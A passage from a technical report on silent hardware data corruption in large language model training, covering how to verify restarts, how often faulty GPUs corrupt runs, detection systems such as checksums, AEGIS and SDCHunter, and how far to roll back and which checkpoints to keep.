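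### Why a smaller cluster is hard to compare

A developer can test a restart by comparing it with an uninterrupted run. After a partial loss, the developer may no longer have the hardware for that comparison, and a run on different hardware can differ for harmless reasons.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) ran the same training configuration on several network layouts. Over 100 steps, the losses differed by up to about 0.01, although nothing was wrong. A failed network card can also cause such a difference, because the communication software may respond by changing its method or number of channels, which changes the order in which it adds the gradients.

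The ByteDance team compared a healthy 64-GPU job with a healthy 128-GPU job and with a 64-GPU job that included a faulty GPU. Changing the job's size affected the results more than the faulty GPU did, partly because training software divides and combines the calculations differently at different scales. If the example run continues on 12 replicas and its loss moves slightly, you can't tell from the loss curve alone whether the restart went wrong.

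ByteDance controls this variation during normal training. It records or fixes the random number sequences, uses calculation methods that always add numbers in the same order, and locks the communication method, the number of channels and the order of messages. With these settings, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance measured a change of less than 0.01 percent in step time and a 70 percent reduction in debugging time. The settings have to be on before a failure, or nobody can repeat the earlier steps exactly.

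### Tests that still work

The developer can always save the state, reload it and compare hashes. If the layout inside each replica is unchanged, each GPU can compare its own shard. If the restart divides the model differently, the software has to hash whole layers instead, because the old and new shards contain different pieces. The hashes should also cover the counters, since those accounted for most of the kinds of damage Plumbline found.

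Matching hashes show that the state was restored intact, but not that the software then uses it correctly. To test that, the run has to repeat some steps. *ZOCheck* (2026), a recovery method for fine-tuning, hashes all the parameters after every step. In its tests, runs with one failure and with three failures matched an uninterrupted run bit for bit. The paper notes that loss curves can overlap even when the recovered state is not identical.

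In the example run, an interruption comes on average 50 steps after the last checkpoint, so the restarted run repeats about 50 steps. These steps can be used to test whether it is the same run. If the run logged a hash of the parameters at every step, the repeated steps should reproduce those hashes. The only extra work is computing the hashes. An exact match requires deterministic settings and replacement servers in the same positions as the old ones.

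If a whole hall is lost, the full steps can't be repeated on the old layout, but the 12 surviving replicas can still be tested individually. Each replica loads the checkpoint, processes the text it was given in the step after that checkpoint, and hashes its gradients before exchanging them with the other replicas. The hash should match the one it logged before the failure, since nothing inside the replica has changed. ByteDance relies on the same property when it replays steps on part of a cluster to find a faulty chip.

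The developer can also test restarting on the new layout. They train for 10 steps from the checkpoint and record a hash, then return to the same checkpoint, train for five steps, save, reload and train for five more. If the second attempt ends with the same hash, restarting made no difference on the new layout, although the test can't show that the new layout agrees with the old one. The 20 steps take almost seven minutes, plus the time for loading and saving. Running the test after every interruption would take more than an hour a day, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes of layout or software.

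Researchers can reconcile a resumed run's data even when the run cannot exactly match an uninterrupted one. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes training with a formal limit on how much a model may reveal about its training examples, which requires counting the updates. One run reached update 40, went back to 35, repeated five updates and finished at 50. Its record shows 55 updates computed and 50 counted, so a reader can account for every update, although the paper does not claim that its resumed runs match uninterrupted ones bit for bit.

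The example run needs the same kind of accounting for its text. A share is the text that one replica processes in one step. Suppose the run fails after step 49,060, restarts from step 49,000 and has now reached step 49,100. The data system handed out 16 × 49,060 shares before the failure and has handed out 16 × 100 since, for a total of 786,560. The current model should have trained on 16 × 49,100 = 785,600 of them. The difference of 960 is the 60 discarded steps times 16 replicas. Any other difference means the run has skipped or repeated text.

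The log has to identify the documents in each share as well as count the shares, because a run that skipped one share and repeated another would still have the right total. After a hall is lost, the calculation is the same except that each new step uses 12 shares.

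## What a silently faulty chip does to a model

Matching hashes and a balanced data log show that a restarted run has the state it saved, but not that the state was correct. If a chip had been getting some of its calculations wrong before the save, the run would restore the resulting errors along with the rest of the state.

### Why memory protection misses arithmetic errors

Error-correcting memory protects only stored numbers. If a GPU multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory computes its check bits from the 7, so the check passes when the GPU reads the number back. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that error correction can miss three or more flipped bits in a stored value.

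Radiation can make a healthy chip err once, but Altenbernd and colleagues describe this as comparatively rare at ground level. The bigger problem in data centres is chips that occasionally produce wrong results because of a lasting defect from manufacturing or wear.

The harm a wrong answer does depends on which bit is wrong. Most training uses a two-byte format in which one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven hold the digits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a gradient of 0.01.

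| Flipped bit | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|
| Lowest digit bit | 0.0101 |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.16 |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit | 0.00004 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |

Altenbernd and colleagues trained a model with 60 million parameters while flipping each bit, one at a time, in the inputs to some multiplications. Only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect. Some of these raised the loss, and flips in the highest exponent bits produced invalid numbers.

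### From one multiplication to every replica

Suppose a faulty GPU in replica 5 of the example run computes a gradient of 0.16 where the other 15 replicas correctly get 0.01. The gradient exchange gives

(15 × 0.01 + 0.16) / 16 ≈ 0.019

which is almost twice the right value. All 16 replicas receive this number and update the parameter in the same way. They still match one another, so comparing their hashes reveals nothing.

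A larger error triggers gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down all the gradients when their combined size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1 and a single wrong gradient of a million, the software divides every gradient by about a million, which leaves the wrong one at about 1 and the rest near zero. A gradient of 10³⁶ is too large to square in ordinary four-byte arithmetic, so the combined size comes out as infinity and the software multiplies every gradient by zero. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this on a single GPU. They point out that a run with many replicas would lose the work of all of them for that step, which is 182 GPU-hours in the example run. The optimizer would still move the parameters, using only its running averages of earlier gradients.

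Adam limits how far one bad gradient can move a parameter, but the error stays in its averages for a long time. If a parameter's gradient is steady except for one value that is 1,000 times too large, but still too small to trigger clipping, the next update is about 3.2 times its normal size with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. After 90 steps, the average gradient m is almost normal, but √v is still about 30 times too large, so the parameter moves at 3 percent of its normal speed. It takes about 6,900 steps, or 38 hours, to get back to 70 percent of that speed. With β₂ = 0.95, it takes only about 210 steps.

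At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced one case of corruption to 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion. All 32 were in a single expert, a block of a layer that processes only some of the text, and had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. If the run used Adam or a similar optimizer, a corrupted gradient could not have caused so large a jump, because one update moves a parameter by at most a few times the learning rate, which is normally far below 1. The error more likely arose during the update or when the server stored or copied the result. In a run like the example run, where every replica updates its own copy, such an error stays in one replica until it is copied to another replica or saved in a checkpoint.

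### Twenty-three faulty GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance examined 23 GPUs with confirmed silent corruption. Ten had failed tests that used real training work, and 13 had disrupted training jobs.

Only 25 percent of the faults appeared in testing before deployment. Another 25 percent appeared within the first two months of use, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent around a year after deployment, so testing new hardware is not enough. Comparing the failure rates of new and year-old GPUs would also require knowing how many GPUs of each age ByteDance was using. Once a GPU started making errors, its error rate usually rose.

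The faults depended on the operation. Plain matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing time in training, but it was the first operation to go wrong on only about 17 percent of the GPUs. Zheng and colleagues took four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication and tested them in several number formats. All four gave correct results in both two-byte formats but wrong results in at least one longer format. The suggested reason is that circuits for longer numbers are larger and have more parts that can fail. Training uses four-byte numbers for the precise copy of the parameters and for the running averages, so such a fault could damage the parts of the training state that last longest.

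Whether a GPU gave wrong answers could also depend on the input. One GPU failed only when the numbers fell within certain ranges, with errors smaller than 0.001, while another failed across the whole range, with errors in the thousands. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the computations in which errors had been detected, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

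Standard monitoring did not reveal the faults. Error reports, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as on healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors was unrelated to the wrong results.

A silent fault can also look like a software bug. In one case, a GPU made an error while sorting pieces of text among the experts. The program crashed a few lines later because two tables no longer had matching sizes, and the error message pointed to code that was correct. In such cases, ByteDance's engineers have often spent days or weeks looking for bugs before suspecting the hardware.

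### How often it happens

ByteDance's other study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), measured how often corruption occurs in production. Software added to the training jobs looked for suspicious results and confirmed them by comparing repeated calculations. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure, such as an invalid loss.

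In one of the incidents, a single bit of a stored number flipped between the forward and backward passes, and the error-correcting code did not catch it. Lei and colleagues suspect that the protection itself had failed. This contradicts the view of Zheng and colleagues that protected memory was not a source of corruption. Another GPU made errors in only one of its matrix units, during 16-bit arithmetic, so the shorter number formats aren't always safe either.

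The example run uses 786,432 GPU-hours a day. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, it would have an incident about every 2.5 days, or 24 in two months. Without special detection, staff would notice about four of them.

The true rate for another developer could be quite different. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. ByteDance also tests its GPUs strictly before use, and a developer that does not would probably have more incidents. The software checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and did not cover every part of the model. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, and there may have been others.

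In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to invalid numbers or silent corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while training the earlier Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. It also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The table scales the ByteDance and Meta figures to the example run.

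| What the rate counts | How often in the example run |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, all 18 incidents | every 2.5 days |
| ByteDance, 13 incidents in the first half | every 1.7 days |
| ByteDance, 5 incidents in the second half | every 4.5 days |
| ByteDance, the 3 visible failures | every 15 days |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions | every 1.9 days |
| Llama 3, 6 interruptions | every 4.5 days |

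Visible failures were nearly eight times as frequent in Meta's 32,000-GPU job as at ByteDance, but Meta found fewer faulty machines per GPU-hour. Meta's overall interruption rate implies that the job used about 57 million GPU-hours, or 8 million for each of its seven faulty servers, while ByteDance found a faulty GPU every 2.7 million. Those seven servers caused 37 interruptions, about five each, while each faulty GPU at ByteDance caused an average of 1.4 incidents. Meta's investigations took from several hours to several days, so its faulty servers may have stayed in use longer. The number of interruptions seems to depend as much on how fast a developer finds faulty machines as on how many it has.

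### Noise, spikes and lasting drift

Most wrong values do little harm. ByteDance changed 10 percent of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent. The loss moved by less than 5 percent at first, and the difference gradually became harder to see.

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Their software made healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. On one machine, about 4 in 100 million values in one type of calculation were wrong, the worst by a factor of nearly ten trillion. Even so, the total error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradients' size on any machine.

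When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the training loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the parameters drifted steadily away. One machine made no errors until step 450, but its model then drifted about as fast as those on machines with far more frequent errors. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only starts the divergence, and that training itself then widens it. An ordinary rounding difference can also start it, so drift alone doesn't prove that a fault has damaged the model.

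A test on fine-tuned models supports this view. Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions, on both faulty and healthy machines. On one set of everyday reasoning questions, models from most of the faulty machines answered at most about 6 percent of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 percent of the answers, so by this measure most of the faulty machines altered the model no more than a harmless random choice did.

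Loss spikes are more dangerous. On the same questions, the loss jumped on three of the faulty machines. Two of the models had time to recover, but on the third machine the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The same machine produced normal models on other sets of questions. A complete failure is easy to notice, but less severe damage from a late spike could be missed.

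Spikes can also be hard to reproduce. When ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint on a cluster with a faulty GPU, six spiked, at varying steps, while others trained normally. An engineer who repeated the run only once might have attributed the spike to chance.

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at times they chose. Faults in the backward pass, where the GPUs compute gradients, did far more harm than those in the forward pass. In one experiment, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 4.30 with faults in one step out of 1,000. In longer runs with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. If each of the example run's 24 incidents did the same, the run would lose about four to five hours in two months. But one incident can include many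 wrong calculations, and the researchers chose particularly harmful faults for these runs, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

The size of a spike in the loss is a poor guide to the lasting damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into different parts of two small models and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Most faults in the forward pass caused large spikes that faded. The exceptions were faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model uses when it processes a given word. These faults barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

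In another test, Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values at a time, 813 times, while training a model with about a billion parameters. The final loss was only 0.017 higher than in a fault-free run, but the model's top prediction for the next piece of text differed from the fault-free model's in about 6 percent of cases. These faults were far more frequent than any that ByteDance found in production, but the test shows that models with similar average loss can still differ in many individual predictions.

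Ma and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on how sharply the loss changes around the model's current parameters. The same faulty machine can therefore do more damage when training is unstable, such as early in a run while the learning rate is still rising.

### Whether losing hardware makes silent faults more likely

The evidence points to slow wear as the cause. According to the hardware vendor's analysis of ByteDance's GPUs, repeated heavy computing puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance, until they make arithmetic errors. A power cut or a cooling failure might add to that stress, but none of these studies compared silent faults before and after such an event.

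A developer would find this hard to measure after a single power cut. At ByteDance's average rate, one hall of the example run would have about three incidents in a month. If the power cut doubled the rate, the hall would have about six, but a hall at the normal rate would also have six or more in about one month out of twelve. The developer would need data from many outages to detect the difference reliably.

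Restarts may themselves increase the risk of errors. On two of the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested, errors were most frequent in the first few steps of a run, probably because starting up puts a heavier load on the system. Two machines are too few to establish that other faulty machines behave the same way, but if they do, each of the example run's 565 restarts could begin with a burst of errors.

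Rebooting can also hide an existing fault. At ByteDance, one GPU had a memory fault that corrupted training, and a diagnostic tool found it. After Lei and colleagues rebooted the system, the GPU passed every test. A month later the corruption returned, and the tool reported the same fault. This was only one GPU, and its fault was in memory rather than arithmetic. But after a hall loses power, every machine in it reboots, and staff are likely to rely on tests like these to decide which machines can return to service.

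A restart can also spread an error. A fault may damage the parameters in only one of the example run's 16 replicas. But one replica can write the large parts of the checkpoint for all 16, and if the damaged replica writes them, the next restart loads the bad parameters into every replica. The same could happen in Meta's system if a returning replica copied its state from a damaged one. In both cases, recovering from a hardware loss spreads the damage from an unrelated fault.

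### What is known about safety behaviour

Nobody appears to have trained a model on faulty hardware and then measured whether it still refuses harmful requests, deceives its users or has dangerous abilities. The studies of corruption measured loss, parameters and ordinary test scores. The closest evidence comes from experiments that altered models after training.

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) reports that deliberately changing less than 0.2 percent of a model's parameters substantially damaged its safety while leaving its general ability largely intact. A faulty chip's errors are not targeted, however. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3 percent of the parameters destroyed safety behaviour, while changing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect.

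Random changes are not always harmless. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random noise in a model's parameters or intermediate results can substantially weaken its safety training. The paper names hardware faults as a possible source of this noise but does not test any. The amount of noise probably explains much of the difference between these results. *AsFT* (2025) describes a "safety basin", a region around a model's parameters where safety survives random changes up to a certain size.

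Rare random faults can also badly degrade a model's overall performance. In 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 eligible parameter bits of a small language model. Most of the damaged models predicted text almost as well as before, but 26 failed badly, and in some of those a single flipped bit was enough to cause the failure. The experiment did not measure safety separately.

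The timing of a fault may matter too. Safety training usually comes late and makes fairly small adjustments to the model. If an error occurs in the main training run, the safety training still acts on the altered model. An error during the safety training, or while the software saves the finished model, leaves less chance of correction.

A faulty chip can also distort a safety check even when the model is sound. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected random faults while models were producing answers. A single fault led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) found that flipped bits can make a model state falsehoods. In a test of dangerous abilities, such an error could make a model fail at a task it can do, and the developer would record the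 model as less dangerous than it is.

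## Finding the faulty chip and the last clean checkpoint

When a developer suspects that a chip is corrupting the run, staff have to find one bad GPU among 32,768. They then need a clean checkpoint, saved before the fault first affected the training state. The methods range from watching numbers the run already logs to repeating part of the training.

### Alarms and vendor tests

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance compared several methods on 40 GPUs with confirmed faults and on faults that they injected themselves:

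| Method | Faulty GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 steps | None |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| Vendor's diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested | Not tested | Training stops |
| SDCHunter, which repeats part of the training | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
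| Comparing every intermediate result | 100% | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

The 40 GPUs appear to be the same 40 that SDCHunter had found in production, so its perfect score on them means little, and the 91 percent is a better measure of its performance.

An alarm on the loss adds no overhead but comes late. In the example run, the delay of 127 steps lasts 42 minutes, long enough for the run to save at least one corrupted checkpoint. The alarm is also likely to miss faults in the queries and keys, which barely change the loss but do the most lasting damage. Altenbernd and colleagues' software monitors the parameter updates instead and repeats the latest step when an update looks harmful. This usually repairs the damage from an irregular fault, which rarely occurs twice in a row, but it works only for errors large enough to make an update look unusual.

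Vendor tests require staff to take the machines out of training, often for hours. Lei and colleagues ran these tests on eight machines with known faults and detected two. An earlier study had reported a detection rate of about 70 percent. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to ByteDance's strict testing before use, which had already removed the machines that fail easily.

Passing a test once is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and the loss went wrong in only one run. If each run has a 2 percent chance of exposing a fault, a 95 percent chance of catching it requires about 150 runs.

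### Comparing hashes between replicas

The replicas should hold identical parameters after every step. If 15 hashes match and replica 5's differs, the fault is in replica 5.

Poolside uses this comparison mainly to catch faulty GPUs. In one run, its engineers traced gradient sizes of around a million to a single machine. Earlier runs had used the same machine, but the numbers inside those models were smaller and the symptoms were slight. Poolside removed the machine and continued training, and the run recovered after a short period. The hashes also exposed software bugs, including several operations in the Muon optimizer that gave slightly different results each time.

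Hashes reveal a fault only if it makes the replicas differ. Suppose a parameter should change from 0.5000 to 0.4999, and a chip in replica 5 makes an error:

| Where the chip makes the error | Result in replica 5 | Result in the other 15 | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the update | 0.5001 | 0.4999 | No |
| In the gradient, before the exchange | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | Yes, but all 16 are wrong |
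| In the update, if the replicas divide the optimizer state | 0.5001 | 0.5001 | Yes, but all 16 are wrong |

In the last case, replica 5 is the only one that updates this parameter, and it sends the wrong value to all the others.

This is a serious limit, because the update takes well under 1 percent of the step and nearly all the arithmetic comes before it. But the update uses four-byte numbers, and some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs made errors only in the longer number formats.

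If the run compares hashes after every update, it can repair replica 5 by copying the state of a healthy replica. If it compares them only every 100 steps, replica 5 may have used the wrong parameters for up to 100 steps and sent the resulting gradients to the others. The other 15 replicas would still agree with one another, but their parameters would all be slightly wrong. At the least, the run should compare hashes just before each save, because one replica may write most of the checkpoint for all 16.

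### A checksum worked by hand

To catch a wrong gradient before the exchange, software has to check the arithmetic that produces it. Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a GPU combines two tables of numbers, A and B, into a third. Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The last entry, from the second row of A and the second column of B, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a faulty GPU flips one bit and returns 58. A checksum exposes the error by comparing row totals calculated in two ways.

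- Adding up the rows of the GPU's answer gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 58 = 101.
- Adding up the rows of B first gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these totals gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

The totals for the second row differ by 8, so the error is in that row. The totals for the second column, 80 and 72, also differ by 8, so the wrong entry is where that row and column meet. Subtracting 8 from it restores the correct value, 50. Checking only the rows would miss two errors in one row that cancel out, such as +8 and −8.

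Checksums need little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiply-add operations, while checking the row totals takes about 50 million, less than 0.1 percent as many.

### Why rounding causes false alarms

The example used whole numbers, but GPUs round their results. Between 512 and 1,024, the usual two-byte format can store only every fourth whole number, so rounding can change a result by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors typically add up to about 74. An error of 8 would be too small to distinguish from rounding, and a threshold low enough to catch it would constantly set off alarms on healthy GPUs.

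The textbook formula for the threshold fails for two-byte numbers in matrices of this size. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the rounding in 20,000 healthy multiplications and set the threshold so that about one healthy multiplication in a million would cause a false alarm. With this threshold, the checksum caught 76 percent of single flips in the exponent bits, short of the 90 percent target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest digits, but those flips change a number by at most about 3 percent.

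Even one false alarm per million multiplications is too many for a large run. If each GPU in the example run did 1,000 multiplications per step, every step would produce about 33 false alarms.

Checksums can still miss corruption when they use more precise numbers. Khosla points out that Ma and colleagues tried checksums with four-byte numbers on their 15 faulty machines and missed the corruption on 14 of them. The real errors were small compared with the other numbers in the matrices.

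### How AEGIS checks a run while it trains

AEGIS, the ByteDance system that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, avoids most of the rounding problem by computing the checksum earlier. A GPU keeps the running total for each entry of the product in four bytes and rounds only the final result to two. AEGIS adds up the rows before this rounding, when the spacing between numbers is 65,536 times finer. In tests by Lei and colleagues, checksums of the rounded results were similarly reliable only when errors were about 10,000 times as large. In production, those checksums never located a faulty GPU.

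When two totals differ by more than usual, AEGIS saves the numbers it needs and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other GPUs. It reports corruption only if the two results are not bit-identical. To limit repeats, it raises its threshold after a suspicious result and lowers it again after a period without one.

To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each version, which takes little extra computation because the training program already repeats the calculation. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found six.

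A chip that makes exactly the same error both times would pass the comparison. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were irregular, but comparing two attempts will mostly find irregular faults.

With all its checks on, AEGIS slowed training by up to 2.6 percent. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86 percent in production by checking only a sample of the multiplications. In the example run, that slowdown would be equivalent to losing about 280 GPUs. The vendor's tests had found faults in two of eight faulty machines. When Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each machine, AEGIS found all eight, though no single check within it did.

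AEGIS also issues warnings when one replica's checksums differ greatly from those of the others, even if it can't confirm an error. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU whose suspected fault no offline test could reproduce, and three came early in training, when unusual numbers are expected.

Another option is to repeat only the calculations where errors are most dangerous. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and use lighter safeguards elsewhere, which slowed training of two small models by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Repeating everything would roughly double the work, although they cite SpareTrain, a method that reduces this overhead by using idle GPU time and calculations that training already repeats.

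### Deterministic training and the two phases of SDCHunter

The gradient exchange spreads a faulty GPU's errors to every replica, so an alarm doesn't always show which GPU is faulty. SDCHunter finds the GPU by replaying part of the run and comparing replicas that do identical work.

The replay requires deterministic training, so ByteDance fixed the random numbers and the order of additions throughout the run. It also turned off software that tries several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest, and rewrote operations whose results depended on which part of the chip finished first.

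Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 percent of step time, which would be under 2 milliseconds per step in the example run. But they used the rewritten operations, so a developer that only turned on the standard deterministic settings might see a larger slowdown.

If the example run's loss jumps, SDCHunter begins its first phase by returning to the latest checkpoint and splitting the 16 replicas into two groups of eight. Both groups train on the same text, so each replica has a twin in the other group that should produce identical results. SDCHunter hashes the results that GPUs pass from one set of layers to the next and compares the hashes between twins.

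If replicas 5 and 13 are twins and their results are the first to differ, one of them probably contains the faulty chip. Later differences are less informative because the next gradient exchange spreads the error through the whole group. To identify the faulty replica, SDCHunter runs the same work on a third replica made up of spare healthy machines and accepts the majority result. In the example run, this would take 2,048 spare GPUs, unless one of the other 14 replicas did the work. The faulty replica is then removed, and the rest resume from a verified checkpoint within an hour.

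In the second phase, the suspect replica and a healthy one repeat the step that went wrong while the other replicas keep training. SDCHunter hashes the intermediate results of every layer and traces the first one that differs to the GPU that computed it, usually in less than an hour.

SDCHunter uses two phases because detailed checks are too slow to run on the whole cluster. Hashing the results of every operation made training take nearly eight times as long, while hashing only the data that GPUs send one another made it take 4.3 percent longer. Detailed monitoring also changed the timing inside the chips, and on two faulty GPUs this made the errors rarer.

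SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance and cut the time to find a faulty GPU from days to under an hour. *OpGuard*, another ByteDance system, compares two runs bit by bit to find the first operation that differs. It has diagnosed more than 20 production problems, including some silent corruption that other checks had missed.

SDCHunter runs only after something else has raised an alarm, so it complements constant monitoring like that of AEGIS but cannot replace it. It can also miss rare faults, because its first phase replays fewer than 100 steps. If a chip makes an error once in 10,000 steps, a 100-step replay has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. A 95 percent chance would take 30,000 steps, or a week in the example run. For such faults, Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the exact data from the incident and replaying it many times offline.

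### A majority vote without a deterministic run

*SCOUT* looks for faulty chips without requiring the whole run to be deterministic. In the example run, 16 GPUs hold the same part of the model, one in each replica. Between training steps, SCOUT gives all 16 the same input and random-number state. Each GPU runs one layer in a deterministic mode and hashes the result, and training then continues unaffected. If 15 hashes match and one differs, SCOUT reports the GPU that produced the different hash.

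Some chips fail only when numbers fall in certain ranges, so SCOUT can also test the input at a tenth and ten times its normal size. Running all three versions every 20 steps on a model with 50 layers would take an estimated 0.3 percent of the computing time.

SCOUT also uses its tests to decide which checkpoints to trust. In models with experts, the amount of text each expert processes varies, so SCOUT runs a list of tests that use different amounts of text. If every test passes, it saves a candidate checkpoint. It marks that checkpoint as verified only after the whole list passes again, since a chip might have gone wrong just after its test in the first round. With 48 tests, one every 20 steps, the newest verified checkpoint in the example run would be between 5 and 11 hours old.

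In one set of tests, SCOUT located all 344 injected faults and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. But the experiments used at most 16 GPUs and no chips with real defects. A majority vote can't reveal an error that all replicas share, and a rare fault may never occur during a test. So a checkpoint that passes verification could still contain an error.

### How far to roll back

The longer a fault stays hidden, the further back the damage goes. Zheng and colleagues estimated how long a faulty GPU would run before its errors showed in the loss, and how many checkpoints it would corrupt in that time. The last two columns apply those times to the example run.

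| Average steps before the fault shows | Polluted checkpoints at ByteDance | Time in the example run | Checkpoints in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 1 | 20 seconds | At most 1 |
| 10 | At most 1 | 3 minutes | At most 1 |
| 100 | About 1 | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 or more | 5.6 hours | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 or more | 56 hours | 100 |

If the example run kept only its last three checkpoints, the oldest would be at most 100 minutes old. After a fault that stayed hidden for 56 hours, none of them would be clean. The 56 hours is an average, and if visible errors came at random, one in 20 such faults would stay hidden for more than a week.

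It is hard to find exactly where the corruption began because replaying steps from a checkpoint doesn't show whether that checkpoint is clean. Healthy hardware will exactly reproduce the steps that followed a corrupted checkpoint, as long as the faulty chip made no new errors during those steps. Staff therefore can't narrow the search by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range. They would have to start from a clean checkpoint and replay every step in order, which takes as long as training again.

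A simpler choice is the newest checkpoint from before the faulty GPU joined the run. It can't contain that GPU's errors, and the developer needs only a log of which machines took part and when to find it. Since the example run replaces machines several times a day, the GPU may have joined recently. If it had been in the run from the start, the developer would have to rely on a verified checkpoint or accept some risk.

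A long rollback after every fault would be impractical in the example run. Repeating 10,000 steps takes 1.8 million GPU-hours, or 3.9 percent of the two-month run. Going back that far after each of about 24 incidents would mean repeating 240,000 of the run's 259,200 steps.

If a fault is mild and occurs early in training, removing the GPU and continuing, as Poolside did, makes more sense than a long rollback. The harmful faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected each set training back by only about 30 to 40 steps. A long rollback is justified if parameters have reached impossible values or the loss does not recover.

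Safety training is much shorter than the main run, so restarting it repeats relatively little work. Later training is also less likely to correct an error made during safety training. Returning to a clean checkpoint should therefore be the normal response at that stage.

### Which old checkpoints to keep

To make a long rollback possible, the run has to keep some old checkpoints. It can leave wider gaps between the older ones, because a long rollback is rare and a few thousand extra steps add proportionally less to it. This schedule would suit the example run:

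| Age of the checkpoints | Keep one every | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 steps (5.6 hours) | 100 steps | 10 | 140 TB |
| 1,000 to 10,000 steps (2.3 days) | 1,000 steps | 9 | 126 TB |
| 10,000 to 60,000 steps (2 weeks) | 10,000 steps | 5 | 70 TB |
| Older | 30,000 steps | 6 | 84 TB |
| Total at the end of the run | | 30 | 420 TB |

The software can follow the schedule using step numbers. For example, once a checkpoint is more than 1,000 steps old, the software deletes it unless its step number is a multiple of 1,000. It should always keep the newest verified checkpoint. Under this schedule, the gaps between checkpoints at most roughly double the work lost to a fault.

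The two-week band comes from the drift in BLOOM's layers, which went unnoticed for 10 days. According to a presentation by Jiang and colleagues, the team needed four more days to diagnose and fix the problem, and the checkpoints became invalid. A developer in that position needs a checkpoint from before the drift began.

Storage is cheap compared with training. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 420 terabytes costs $8,400 a month, which would pay for less than eight minutes of the example run at $2 per GPU-hour. Keeping all 2,592 checkpoints would take 36 petabytes by the end and cost about $730,000 over the two months, as much as 11 hours of training. That is still less than one 56-hour rollback would cost, so a developer with enough storage could reasonably keep every checkpoint.

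When a run deletes a checkpoint, it should keep the manifest containing the checkpoint's hashes. The manifest takes up little space, and staff can use it to check whether a later replay reaches the same state.

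## Interrupted episodes in reinforcement learning and in safety tests

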